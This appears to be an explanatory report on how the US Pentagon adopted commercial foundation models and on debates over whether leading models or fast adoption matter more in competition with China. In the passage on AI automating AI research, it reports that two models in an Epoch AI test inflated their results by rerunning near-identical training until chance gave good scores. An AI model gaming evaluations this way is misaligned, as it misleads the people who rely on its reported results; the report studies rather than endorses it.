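# Foundation models, US military readiness and competition with China

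## What foundation models are and how the US military came to use them

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence model that its developer trains on a very broad range of data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Since 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War) has bought such models from their commercial developers, and senior officials argue that American military strength depends on staying ahead of China in the technology. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how the models work and where the military uses them.

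### How one model comes to do many jobs

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that trains on broad data, generally without human labelling, and that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. In rough outline, to train a language model, a developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set more or less at random. A program gives the network some text and has it predict the next word or piece of a word. The program then compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of web pages, books and computer code. Nobody has to label examples by hand, because the text contains the right answers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

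The trained model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it needs adapting to be useful, which costs little compared with the initial training. A developer can fine-tune the model by training it further on a small set of examples of the wanted behaviour. A user can instead describe the task in a prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, without changing the model's parameters. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) calls this in-context learning and notes that researchers had not observed it in smaller models with less training data. Software around the model can also search documents and add relevant passages to the prompt, or let the model operate other programs over a series of steps, in which case the system is called an agent.

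A foundation model can summarise forty reports for an intelligence analyst, turn a logistics clerk's list of shortages into a supply request, and repair a programmer's broken script. It does all three by producing text in response to text, and its training data contained something like each task. Only the prompt and the attached documents differ. Older military AI was trained for specific tasks. For example, an image model can pick out vehicles in drone video because its developers trained it on pictures of vehicles. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), by Alan Hickey of OpenAI, treats this ease of switching between domains as the feature that distinguishes foundation models from earlier machine learning. With modest further work, a model that a firm tunes for commercial logistics can also help to run a military supply chain.

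Frontier models are the most advanced foundation models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one now. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private, and customers send requests to the model through an interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, and anyone, including a foreign army, can download, run and alter them. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that a military might care about open models because it could run one on its own machines, retrain it on classified data, and hire a different contractor to maintain it.

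Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run models. According to Hickey, the compute used to train the most advanced models doubled about every ten months between 2015 and 2022. Training a large model takes far more compute than adapting one. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described plans for data centres sized accordingly: sites of 100 megawatts or more to train the largest models on classified data, regional sites of 10 megawatts or more for fine-tuning, and portable units of up to one megawatt for use near the fighting. Developers can save compute through distillation, in which they train a model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains part of the stronger model's ability without the developer having to repeat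 all the work behind it.

### What readiness means

The Pentagon officially defines readiness as the ability of forces to fight and do what their missions require. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which gives this definition, adds that the concept raises the question "readiness for what?" For example, a force ready to strike Iran may not be ready to fight China over Taiwan.

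People also use "readiness" in two senses, as Rumbaugh (2017) explained to Congress in *Defining Readiness*. The broad sense is whether the military can do what the nation asks of it, which takes in nearly everything about a military. The narrow sense is the state of training and maintenance for a force of a given size with given weapons. Military planners call the size of the force "force structure" and the sophistication of its weapons "modernisation". A navy can own many new ships and still be unready because half of them are waiting for repair. A small force with old equipment can be entirely ready for a modest mission. Force structure, modernisation and readiness in the narrow sense can trade off, since good training may make up for a smaller force. The Pentagon's instruction lists all three as separate dimensions of what it calls strategic readiness.

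The distinction matters for AI because claims about "strength" or "dominance" blur it. A drone swarm steered by a model is a new weapon, so it counts as modernisation. A model that helps a mechanic get a grounded aircraft flying sooner improves readiness in the narrow sense. Evidence that AI helps with one does not show that it helps with the other.

A model could plausibly affect readiness in several ways. The most obvious is staff work, meaning the planning, summarising and form-filling done at headquarters. When the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its internal AI portal, it said the tool was for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration (Air Force Personnel Center, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). In intelligence, a model could help with reading and watching, which is often the bottleneck because sensors collect more than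 analysts can look at. In cyber operations, a model that finds software flaws can help to fix them on friendly networks or exploit them on hostile ones. In maintenance, a model can go through manuals and repair records and help to predict which part will fail, which directly affects one official measure, the share of weapon systems able to perform an assigned mission. In training, a model can simulate opponents, and the Pentagon has a simulation project, Ender's Foundry, for developing tactics.

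None of these routes provides spare parts or sailors. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, listed 12 persistent readiness challenges in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service quotes GAO's finding that readiness has declined over two decades, in part because the services must maintain old systems while they buy new ones. A model might reduce the related paperwork without solving that problem.

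### From a task force to eight suppliers

The Pentagon's adoption of these models began with Task Force Lima, a group that the deputy secretary of defense set up in August 2023 to study generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. It was part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Stanley now heads. Radha Plumb, then the office's head, told reporters that the group had gone through hundreds of tasks over twelve months and sorted the promising ones into 15 areas, according to the trade outlet DefenseScoop. Some areas were in warfighting, such as command and control, and others in administration, such as financial management.

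CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) found that the models produced hallucinations (fluent statements that are false) and had security holes, and that testers had few good ways to evaluate them. It also found that even the most advanced trials were already short of compute, and that procurement rules designed for hardware hindered software that needs continuous testing. It advised the Pentagon to rely on commercial models, do its own research only where these fell short, and close the task force. A successor, described in CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, took over the trials.

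Meanwhile, companies were putting foundation models on classified networks. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, stated in June 2024 that it was the first to deploy frontier models on classified government networks. In November 2024 the data-analysis contractor Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its own software.

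On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each allowing it to spend up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) said the aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence. The Pentagon did not name the missions, but Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that it had earlier mentioned intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection.

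GenAI.mil followed on 9 December 2025. It is a web portal where the department's military personnel, civilians and contractors can use commercial models as chatbots, on a network that the Pentagon has certified for sensitive but unclassified information. It opened with only Google's Gemini. The War Department (2025) presented it as a step towards an "AI-first" workforce. By May 2026 it had passed 1.2 million users. The launch was hasty. Fortune (2026), citing DefenseScoop, reports that a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on office computers, and that people in at least one Army office wondered whether hackers had put it there.

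The portal still does less than the commercial products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official with access who said in September 2026 that other software could not connect to the portal, that it did not work inside the official's inbox, and that the official could not build agents on it. Stanley had told Congress in May that the platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents, so access presumably varies between offices. ChatGPT and Grok became available on the portal only around the end of August 2026, about thirteen months after their makers signed contracts in July 2025.

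The Pentagon had relied on a single model supplier, Anthropic, for classified work. In January 2026 it adopted a strategy to speed up the use of AI, and soon afterwards it fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A letter to the department from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) pointed out that SpaceX now includes xAI, so three of the four suppliers from 2025 are on the list. The agreements cover what the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* calls "lawful operational use" on networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems.

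The increase from one company to eight overstates the change somewhat, because several of the eight mainly supply chips or cloud computing, and some were still settling contract details on the day of the announcement, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported. The department gave no date for the models to become available. Still, the policy had changed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a television interviewer that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible".

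### Maven Smart System

Language models have come closest to combat in Maven Smart System, the software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon to gather battlefield data and help staffs find and strike targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because analysts could not keep up with drone video. Google worked on the project at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The ceiling on Palantir's contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in May 2025. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with a settled place in the budget, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, which draws on a Reuters report. By May 2026, more than 50,000 people used it.

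CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account of how the system works. The software takes in data from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, trained by specialists for this one job, find possible targets in the images and mark each with a yellow box on a shared map. An analyst checks the label. When an operator selects a target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could reach it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Before Maven, according to Stanley, staff moved each detection by hand through eight or nine separate systems.

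Computer vision, not the language model, does the spotting in Maven. The language model sits in a separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which passes a user's request and the relevant data to whichever model the Pentagon has approved. Officers can use this layer to question Maven in ordinary English, have it process uploaded documents, or build assistants for recurring tasks. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, has said that language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections.

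How much this adds is unclear. An unnamed intelligence official, cited by CSIS from Katrina Manson's book on the project, estimated a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. *AI in Iran* (2026), by the defence market research firm Forecast International, describes Claude as a late addition that coordinates Maven's other modules, and argues that Maven could run without it, but with more manual steps. The report acknowledges that its account of Maven's structure is partly speculative.

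The break with Anthropic was a rough test of this point, because the Pentagon had to remove Claude from a system it had been using in a war. In September 2026 Michael told reporters that Maven had moved to other models months earlier, that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", and that they found Grok much faster. In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, who like Michael had reason to call the change painless, said that the replacement had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

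If Sankar is right, the particular model mattered less than the data, the software and the trained staff around it. Michael draws a different lesson from the same episode, that troops would have been stuck with a worse tool if the sole supplier had fallen behind the frontier. He had said at the launch of GenAI.mil that there is "no prize for second place" in the race for AI. The switch does not show which of them is right, because the replacements were American frontier models too. Nor does it show what would happen if American models as a group lost their lead over China's, or how much military strength that lead, which observers measure in months, provides.

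## The case that leading models are a condition of military strength

Some officials and scholars think the American lead in AI models adds greatly to the country's military strength, because its forces increasingly work through models that American companies build. Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, put it most bluntly in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026): "military predominance is a derivative of AI model supremacy." Elbaum argues that the Pentagon will keep a strategic advantage for as long as companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI stay ahead.

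The Department of War (2026) made a similar view official in a memorandum that its secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January. Hegseth described military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future, and told the department to turn American strengths in computing, model-building and finance into "Military AI Dominance". Cameron Stanley, who has to carry out much of this, defended the position in September 2026 at a public event covered by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. He said that "the U.S. tech sector is ahead" and is "going to stay ahead", and that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

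### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case runs like this:

1. A more capable general model improves many military tasks at once.
2. Commercial developers replace their models every few months, so a force that keeps an old one falls behind.
3. A lead compounds, because better models help their owners build the next ones sooner.
4. A country that loses the lead in models therefore loses military advantage.

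A better general model could improve every task that depends on it in the same week, whereas a better radar improves only a force's radar capability. Elbaum says some of the Pentagon's most advanced systems already depend on frontier models, and he names Maven and Lattice, the latter being software that the defence company Anduril uses to link sensors to weapons. He overstates Maven's dependence, because it does not rely on a language model to find targets.

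AI's military effect might extend beyond individual tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the National Defense University, the Pentagon's graduate school for senior officers, argue that AI systems increasingly filter the information commanders see and shape their options. They conclude that superiority comes less from better sensors or faster weapons than from control over the conditions in which people decide. If they are right, a force with the worse model could be at a disadvantage even with equal weapons. None of these writers measures the gain on any particular task, though.

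The claim that models age quickly is easier to check. Elbaum puts the release cycle at four to six months, so a unit that took a year to install a new model would finish two or three releases behind. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, and the difference in their scores has been about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A military that runs closed models four months late therefore has models roughly as capable as those anyone, including a rival army, can download.

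Stanley made his remark about disarmament hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in the United States, and eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI developers to slow down. The remark concerns the last step, because calling a slowdown "disarmament" treats models as something close to weapons, which makes sense only if a better model turns into military power fairly directly. The phrase also covers only a slowdown by one side, so Stanley's objection does not apply to the joint pause that Senator Bernie Sanders has urged Trump and Xi to negotiate. Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development on the day Stanley spoke.

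Stanley's evidence of progress was that up to two million people a week now use GenAI.mil, whereas perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI before it. These numbers show that the Pentagon has spread the technology widely, but not whether American models are better than Chinese ones or how much the difference matters to users.

### What Hegseth ordered

Most of the orders in the Department of War's memorandum follow from the claim that models age quickly. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", and he told CDAO to work with suppliers to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion", so companies that update their military products slowly should lose business to faster ones.

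Software normally needs an official's authorisation to operate before it can run on a military network, and the security checks can take a long time. Hegseth listed these authorisations among possible "blockers", together with testing, certification, contracting and hiring rules. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also told programme managers to buy systems with open interfaces, so that one company's model can replace another's without the original contractor's help. Without such interfaces, a new model might force engineers to rebuild the software around it, making the 30-day target hard to meet. Even so, ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil more than seven months after the order.

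The seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are meant to show the rest of the department how fast it is now expected to work. Each has a single accountable leader who reports every month, and each had six months to demonstrate something to real users.

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pair elite units with technology companies to test ways of fighting with and against AI |
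| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up simulation, so that forces stay ahead of opponents who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" |
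| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give three million staff access to leading American models |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Work out how to build and deploy agents for office work |

The projects depend on frontier models to different degrees. Agent Network and the two administrative projects need strong general models. Swarm Forge could probably achieve much of its aim with small, specialised models that run on the equipment itself. Project Grant's aim is too vague to tell. So even if all seven succeeded, that would not show that a lead in frontier models was the reason.

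Hegseth also gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Suppliers usually attach a usage policy that rules out certain purposes, but under the new clause only the law would set limits. This too follows from the view that leading models are a source of strength, because a leading model does little for a force that isn't allowed to use it for its mission. But the Pentagon can also lose access to a leading model if the supplier refuses to sign. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a briefing for contractors, lawyers at Holland & Knight foresaw tension between the clause and the safety guardrails common in commercial products. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic began with a dispute of this kind.

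In the memorandum's most contested sentence, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend. Hegseth estimated neither risk, and his judgment is much easier to accept for a chatbot that drafts memos than for an agent that helps manage a battle.

Other advocates of fast adoption are more cautious. Elbaum writes that the department "is moving faster than its oversight mechanisms can sustain", and that its tests cannot keep up with frequent updates, any of which may change how a model behaves. Annett and Giordano warn that competitive pressure can reduce an institution's tolerance for careful evaluation. Hegseth's order to treat testing as a possible blocker, which he gave in a memorandum about winning a race, looks like an example of this.

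### Whether a lead compounds

How much weight speed should get relative to safety depends partly on whether a country that falls behind can catch up. A delay of a few months loses a few months' advantage if the country can catch up within months, but the loss might be permanent if the leader keeps pulling further ahead.

Neither Hegseth nor Elbaum explains why a lead should grow. Hegseth writes about "learning speed", meaning how quickly forces try out and improve new tools. Elbaum wants American developers to launch the next model by the time a rival has copied the last one, which would keep the lead steady. The argument for a growing lead comes mostly from people who study AI companies.

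RAND's *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) contains an early version of the argument that AI can speed up its own development. AI researchers make progress mainly by running experiments. Many of the steps, such as building a prototype or checking that a training run is efficient, are easy to specify and score, so companies can hand them to AI agents. Better agents then produce better models sooner, and those models make better agents. RAND judged that the effect was still minor at the time.

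By 2026 AI's role in AI research and development was no longer minor, at least at Anthropic. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimated that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "led" means that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

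One reason to be careful with the 26% is that Anthropic used its own models to measure how much they contributed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, had Claude examine how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation.

The other is that Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the company gets. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time, Claude finished its part instantly, and everything else took as long as before. Projects would then take 74% of the time they used to, making the company about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips.

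METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models, on well-defined tasks, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also noted that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders cannot examine much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

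*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test from October 2026 that weighs against these figures. Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

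Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models did better, probably because their training data included the human paper, but still fell short of the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call progress "exceptionally fast". The test covered one technique on a budget that is tiny by the standards of a leading laboratory, so it is weak evidence of what a company can do with its best unreleased model.

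The Anthropic and Epoch AI results are compatible because Anthropic counted tasks that Claude mostly carried out under supervision, while Epoch AI had models find an idea, test it and report on it alone. Anthropic's and METR's estimates suggest that a leading company can speed up its work while its researchers stay in charge, so a lead of months could grow. Epoch AI's test is evidence that models cannot yet sustain this work without those researchers, so a country could not yet pull ahead of its rivals by relying on models alone.

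Acceleration at one company widens its lead only if rivals do not accelerate as well. Suppose a company is four months ahead and then doubles its pace. If the follower never speeds up, after a year the leader is ahead by 16 months' worth of progress at the old pace. If the follower doubles its pace at the same time, the gap stays at four months' worth of progress, but the follower now covers that in two months, so the lead in calendar time halves. If the follower doubles its pace four months late, the gap in ability doubles to eight months' worth of progress, but the lead in calendar time, which is the figure observers usually report, is still four months.

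Which of these is closest to the truth depends on how fast Chinese developers get the same tools, and the figures from Anthropic and METR cover only one American company. The models behind Anthropic's latest acceleration are unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so competitors cannot use them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report on the ground that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. This implies that competitors could copy the methods if they knew them. Once a company releases a model, rivals can also use it for their own research and train on its outputs. A growing lead is therefore possible, but nobody has yet shown one between the two countries.

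### Liaisons in laboratories and early access

People who see leading models as a condition of military strength generally want the government to keep advanced chips away from China, buy computing power for the military, reject any slowdown that binds only the United States, and get new models to the forces quickly. Elbaum agrees with much of this but thinks it is not enough, because export controls on chips do not stop a rival from training on the outputs of American models. He wants the Pentagon to gain time before a model becomes public.

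He would start by placing CDAO staff in the leading laboratories as liaisons. Company representatives already help the military adopt finished products, but the liaisons would follow models still in development and report their expected abilities months ahead. When the liaisons saw a jump in ability with military uses, the Pentagon would negotiate a period of exclusive access before public release. The National Security Council would issue a "strategic overmatch" designation as legal cover for the delay, and CDAO would build the model into important systems in the meantime. The government would pay the company an "overmatch premium" because waiting would lose it sales and perhaps staff.

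A 2026 executive order sets a partial precedent by letting federal agencies get voluntary early access to some frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Elbaum proposes a longer and more restrictive arrangement that would delay a model when it seems useful to the armed forces, whereas existing company policies delay a model when it seems dangerous.

A rival can start copying a model within days of its release, but Elbaum argues that even a modest head start would leave the rival always copying the previous generation, because a new model appears every four to six months. The head start helps only if the Pentagon uses the time. The department took more than seven months to put ChatGPT on an unclassified portal, so a head start of two or three months could end before anyone in uniform had used the new model. Delaying public release would also hold back American businesses and other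 researchers, including those who might have used the new model to build the next one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lead compounds.

Elbaum concedes that access to frontier models is "only a necessary condition", and that an operational edge also requires the forces to integrate, test and deploy them successfully. The second half of his plan therefore covers what happens after delivery. The Pentagon would keep retraining its models on fresh data from the regions where its forces operate. Automated checks, which he calls safety floors, would stop updates from removing capabilities the previous version had. Engineers would connect the models to each other and to existing military systems.

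He writes that data matters so much because, in an era of "AI model parity", forces differ mainly in how specific and fresh their data are. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that military predominance derives from supremacy in models. If rivals' models are about equally good, a military needs a comparable model, better data and better integration, and it could have all three without its country leading in models.

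## The case that adoption matters more than having the best model

Other writers start from the parity that Elbaum mentions. They argue that if the best Chinese models are only months behind, a military gains more by adopting good models quickly and widely than by having the best one. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that competition depends more on "how broadly a military integrates a capability" than on who fields the most advanced system first. Jordan Kane is a fellow at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and Hamza Chaudhry works on national security at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit.

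A June 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, goes further and calls the American lead "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in the article, is more cautious and thinks that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster, connects them to command systems and has better operational data.

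Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, expects leads in AI to be short because good ideas reach rivals within months. AI developers publish many of their methods, and the chips are sold around the world. By contrast, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, even though nuclear physics has been in textbooks for most of a century, because governments can restrict access to enriched uranium. Dotterrer concludes that the country that fields AI fastest will win.

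### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding distinguishes a country's ability to produce breakthroughs (innovation capacity) from its ability to spread them across the economy (diffusion capacity). He thinks diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies such as electricity and, probably, AI. These keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and pay off only when people change other things to suit them. Ding argues that the United States rose economically between 1870 and 1914 more by adapting machine tools to nearly every branch of industry than by leading in new sectors such as chemicals and electricity.

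Electricity shows why new technologies take so long to spread. Factory owners saved little energy when they swapped a central steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which required new equipment and a new layout. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

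In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply the theory to armed forces. They expect the military benefits of a general-purpose technology to arrive late, through many modest improvements and a more productive arms industry. They also expect the technology to favour militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it, because most of its engineers and uses are in the civilian economy.

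Ding and Dafoe compare Britain and Russia around the First World War. The Russian army tried hard to electrify, funding research, training scientists and buying more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans could listen to its marching orders. Russia's general backwardness might explain this, so Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, which need a much narrower set of skills. There Russia came far closer to Britain, with some boats as good as any abroad. This suggests that the weak electrical industry itself held the army back, although two countries and two technologies make a small test.

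In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) warned that his theory is mainly about economic growth and that putting innovation first may be right for military power. He added that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to spread it through its branches. His theory therefore gives some support to the view that adoption decides military strength, but he does not claim to have shown this.

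### What a lead is worth after delays

Simple arithmetic can turn the argument into something checkable. Call the time between a model's public release and its routine use by military units the fielding delay. Then:

effective lead = capability lead − (own fielding delay − rival's fielding delay)

Suppose Chinese developers trail American ones by eight months, and American forces take eight months to field a model while Chinese forces take three. In December, American units are using models released in April. Chinese units are using models released in September, which are about as good as American models from January of the same year. The American forces are therefore three months ahead, rather than eight. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published a reliable figure for the Chinese delay.

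| Capability lead | American delay | Chinese delay | Effective lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 8 months | 11 months | 3 months | 0 |
| 8 months | 14 months | 3 months | −3 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 3 months | −1 month |
| 8 months | 24 months | 24 months | 8 months |

The effective lead turns negative when the US military's delay in adopting models exceeds the Chinese military's by more than the capability lead. Chinese units then have better models than American units, even though American companies make the best ones.

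The last row is a problem for The Cipher Brief's version of the argument because the United States keeps its full lead if both militaries take two years to absorb a model. Slow absorption eliminates a lead only if the rival absorbs models faster.

Cutting a month from the fielding delay adds as much to the effective lead as extending the capability lead by a month. The Pentagon can do a lot to shorten the delay but little to extend the capability lead, which is probably the best practical reason to concentrate on adoption. If the Pentagon met its rule of fielding models within 30 days, the effective lead in the example would rise from three months to ten.

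However, the formula leaves out how much of the force uses a model. A model that one headquarters uses every day and the rest of the force ignores has a short fielding delay, but Ding and Dafoe would hardly count it as adopted. They make the same point about an army that buys a single dynamo. The formula also assumes that each side uses its own country's models, but a Chinese unit could download an American open-weight model.

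### Which side adopts faster

People who put adoption first disagree about which country is better at it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (January 2026) describes China's military AI effort as an "adoption contest" that Beijing has organised itself to win. Under military-civil fusion, China's policy of steering civilian technology towards military use, a commercial technique can enter military procurement and then spread through follow-on contracts. The institute thinks the United States, by contrast, invents well but adopts badly. It therefore welcomed Hegseth's January memorandum, especially the order that every service and command name at least three projects modelled on the pace-setting ones.

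Ding reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the two economies. In his 2023 testimony he sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups. China's average world ranking was 13.8 on innovation, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, against 26.9 for the United States. He also counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and 29 Chinese ones. In a conversation that CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* summarises, he advised Washington to focus on "running fast" rather than on restricting China's access to technology.

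Ding's figures are old, and they describe companies and universities. In the same testimony he repeated a judgment that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months", which is no longer true. More recent adoption figures are also less favorable to the United States. Stanford's AI Index of April 2026, cited by The Cipher Brief, ranks it 24th in the world at 28%, compared with 61% in Singapore.

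The institute's evidence has a different weakness. It cites a study of 2,857 contract award notices connected with AI in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. These notices are evidence that the PLA is buying AI, but they don't show whether its units use it. Applying the formula to China requires knowing how long a model takes to go from release to routine use there, and neither Ding nor the institute gives that figure. The claim that China fields AI faster is plausible, but for now the evidence for it is mostly about how Chinese institutions are supposed to work.

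### How long American forces wait

The American delay is easier to study, although it varies a lot. The Pentagon announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that OpenAI later planned to make it available in July. ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, together with Grok, nearly seven months after the announcement. It took that long to connect a new supplier, but a newer version of ChatGPT might now reach the portal much sooner, so seven months may overstate the delay for the next model.

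Much of the wait comes from the authorisation to operate. Courtney (2026), a US Navy lieutenant, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that it takes three to six months or longer in all three of the services he studied. Kane and Chaudhry say that a single authorisation can take twelve to eighteen months, and that nobody in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers reported less than six. With the eight-month lead and three-month Chinese delay from the example, a six-month wait would leave the United States five months ahead, and an eighteen-month wait would leave it seven months behind.

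Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive some of the rules, but Courtney notes that it deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. It doesn't create a standing procedure for one service to accept another's approval. Congress has written such acceptance into law, but Kane and Chaudhry found that accepting an approval often still means repeating the whole review. Edwards reports that the Pentagon is trying AI agents on the paperwork.

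Other shortages, of skilled people and usable data, remain after approval. Kane and Chaudhry write that a new engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance, and that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts leave the rights with the vendor. Dotterrer adds that officers in the Army's AI Scholars programme, which trains them in machine learning, do worse in promotion than the force at large. The US Navy had similar trouble keeping electrical experts. In 1896 one of its officers, B. A. Fiske, complained that most of the men who had mastered electricity had left for civilian jobs.

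Kane and Chaudhry also make the overly sweeping claim that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and has said nothing about their status. GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, was plainly running. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reports that the Pentagon publicly launched Agent Network in late June. Swarm Forge had a week of demonstrations by drone and robotics companies scheduled for 22 to 26 June, according to Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*. But according to the Agent Network announcement, testing was still to come, and a launch is weaker evidence than a trial in which soldiers do their jobs better. The criticism seems fair if it means that the department has not shown the public what most of the projects can do.

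### What two million users show

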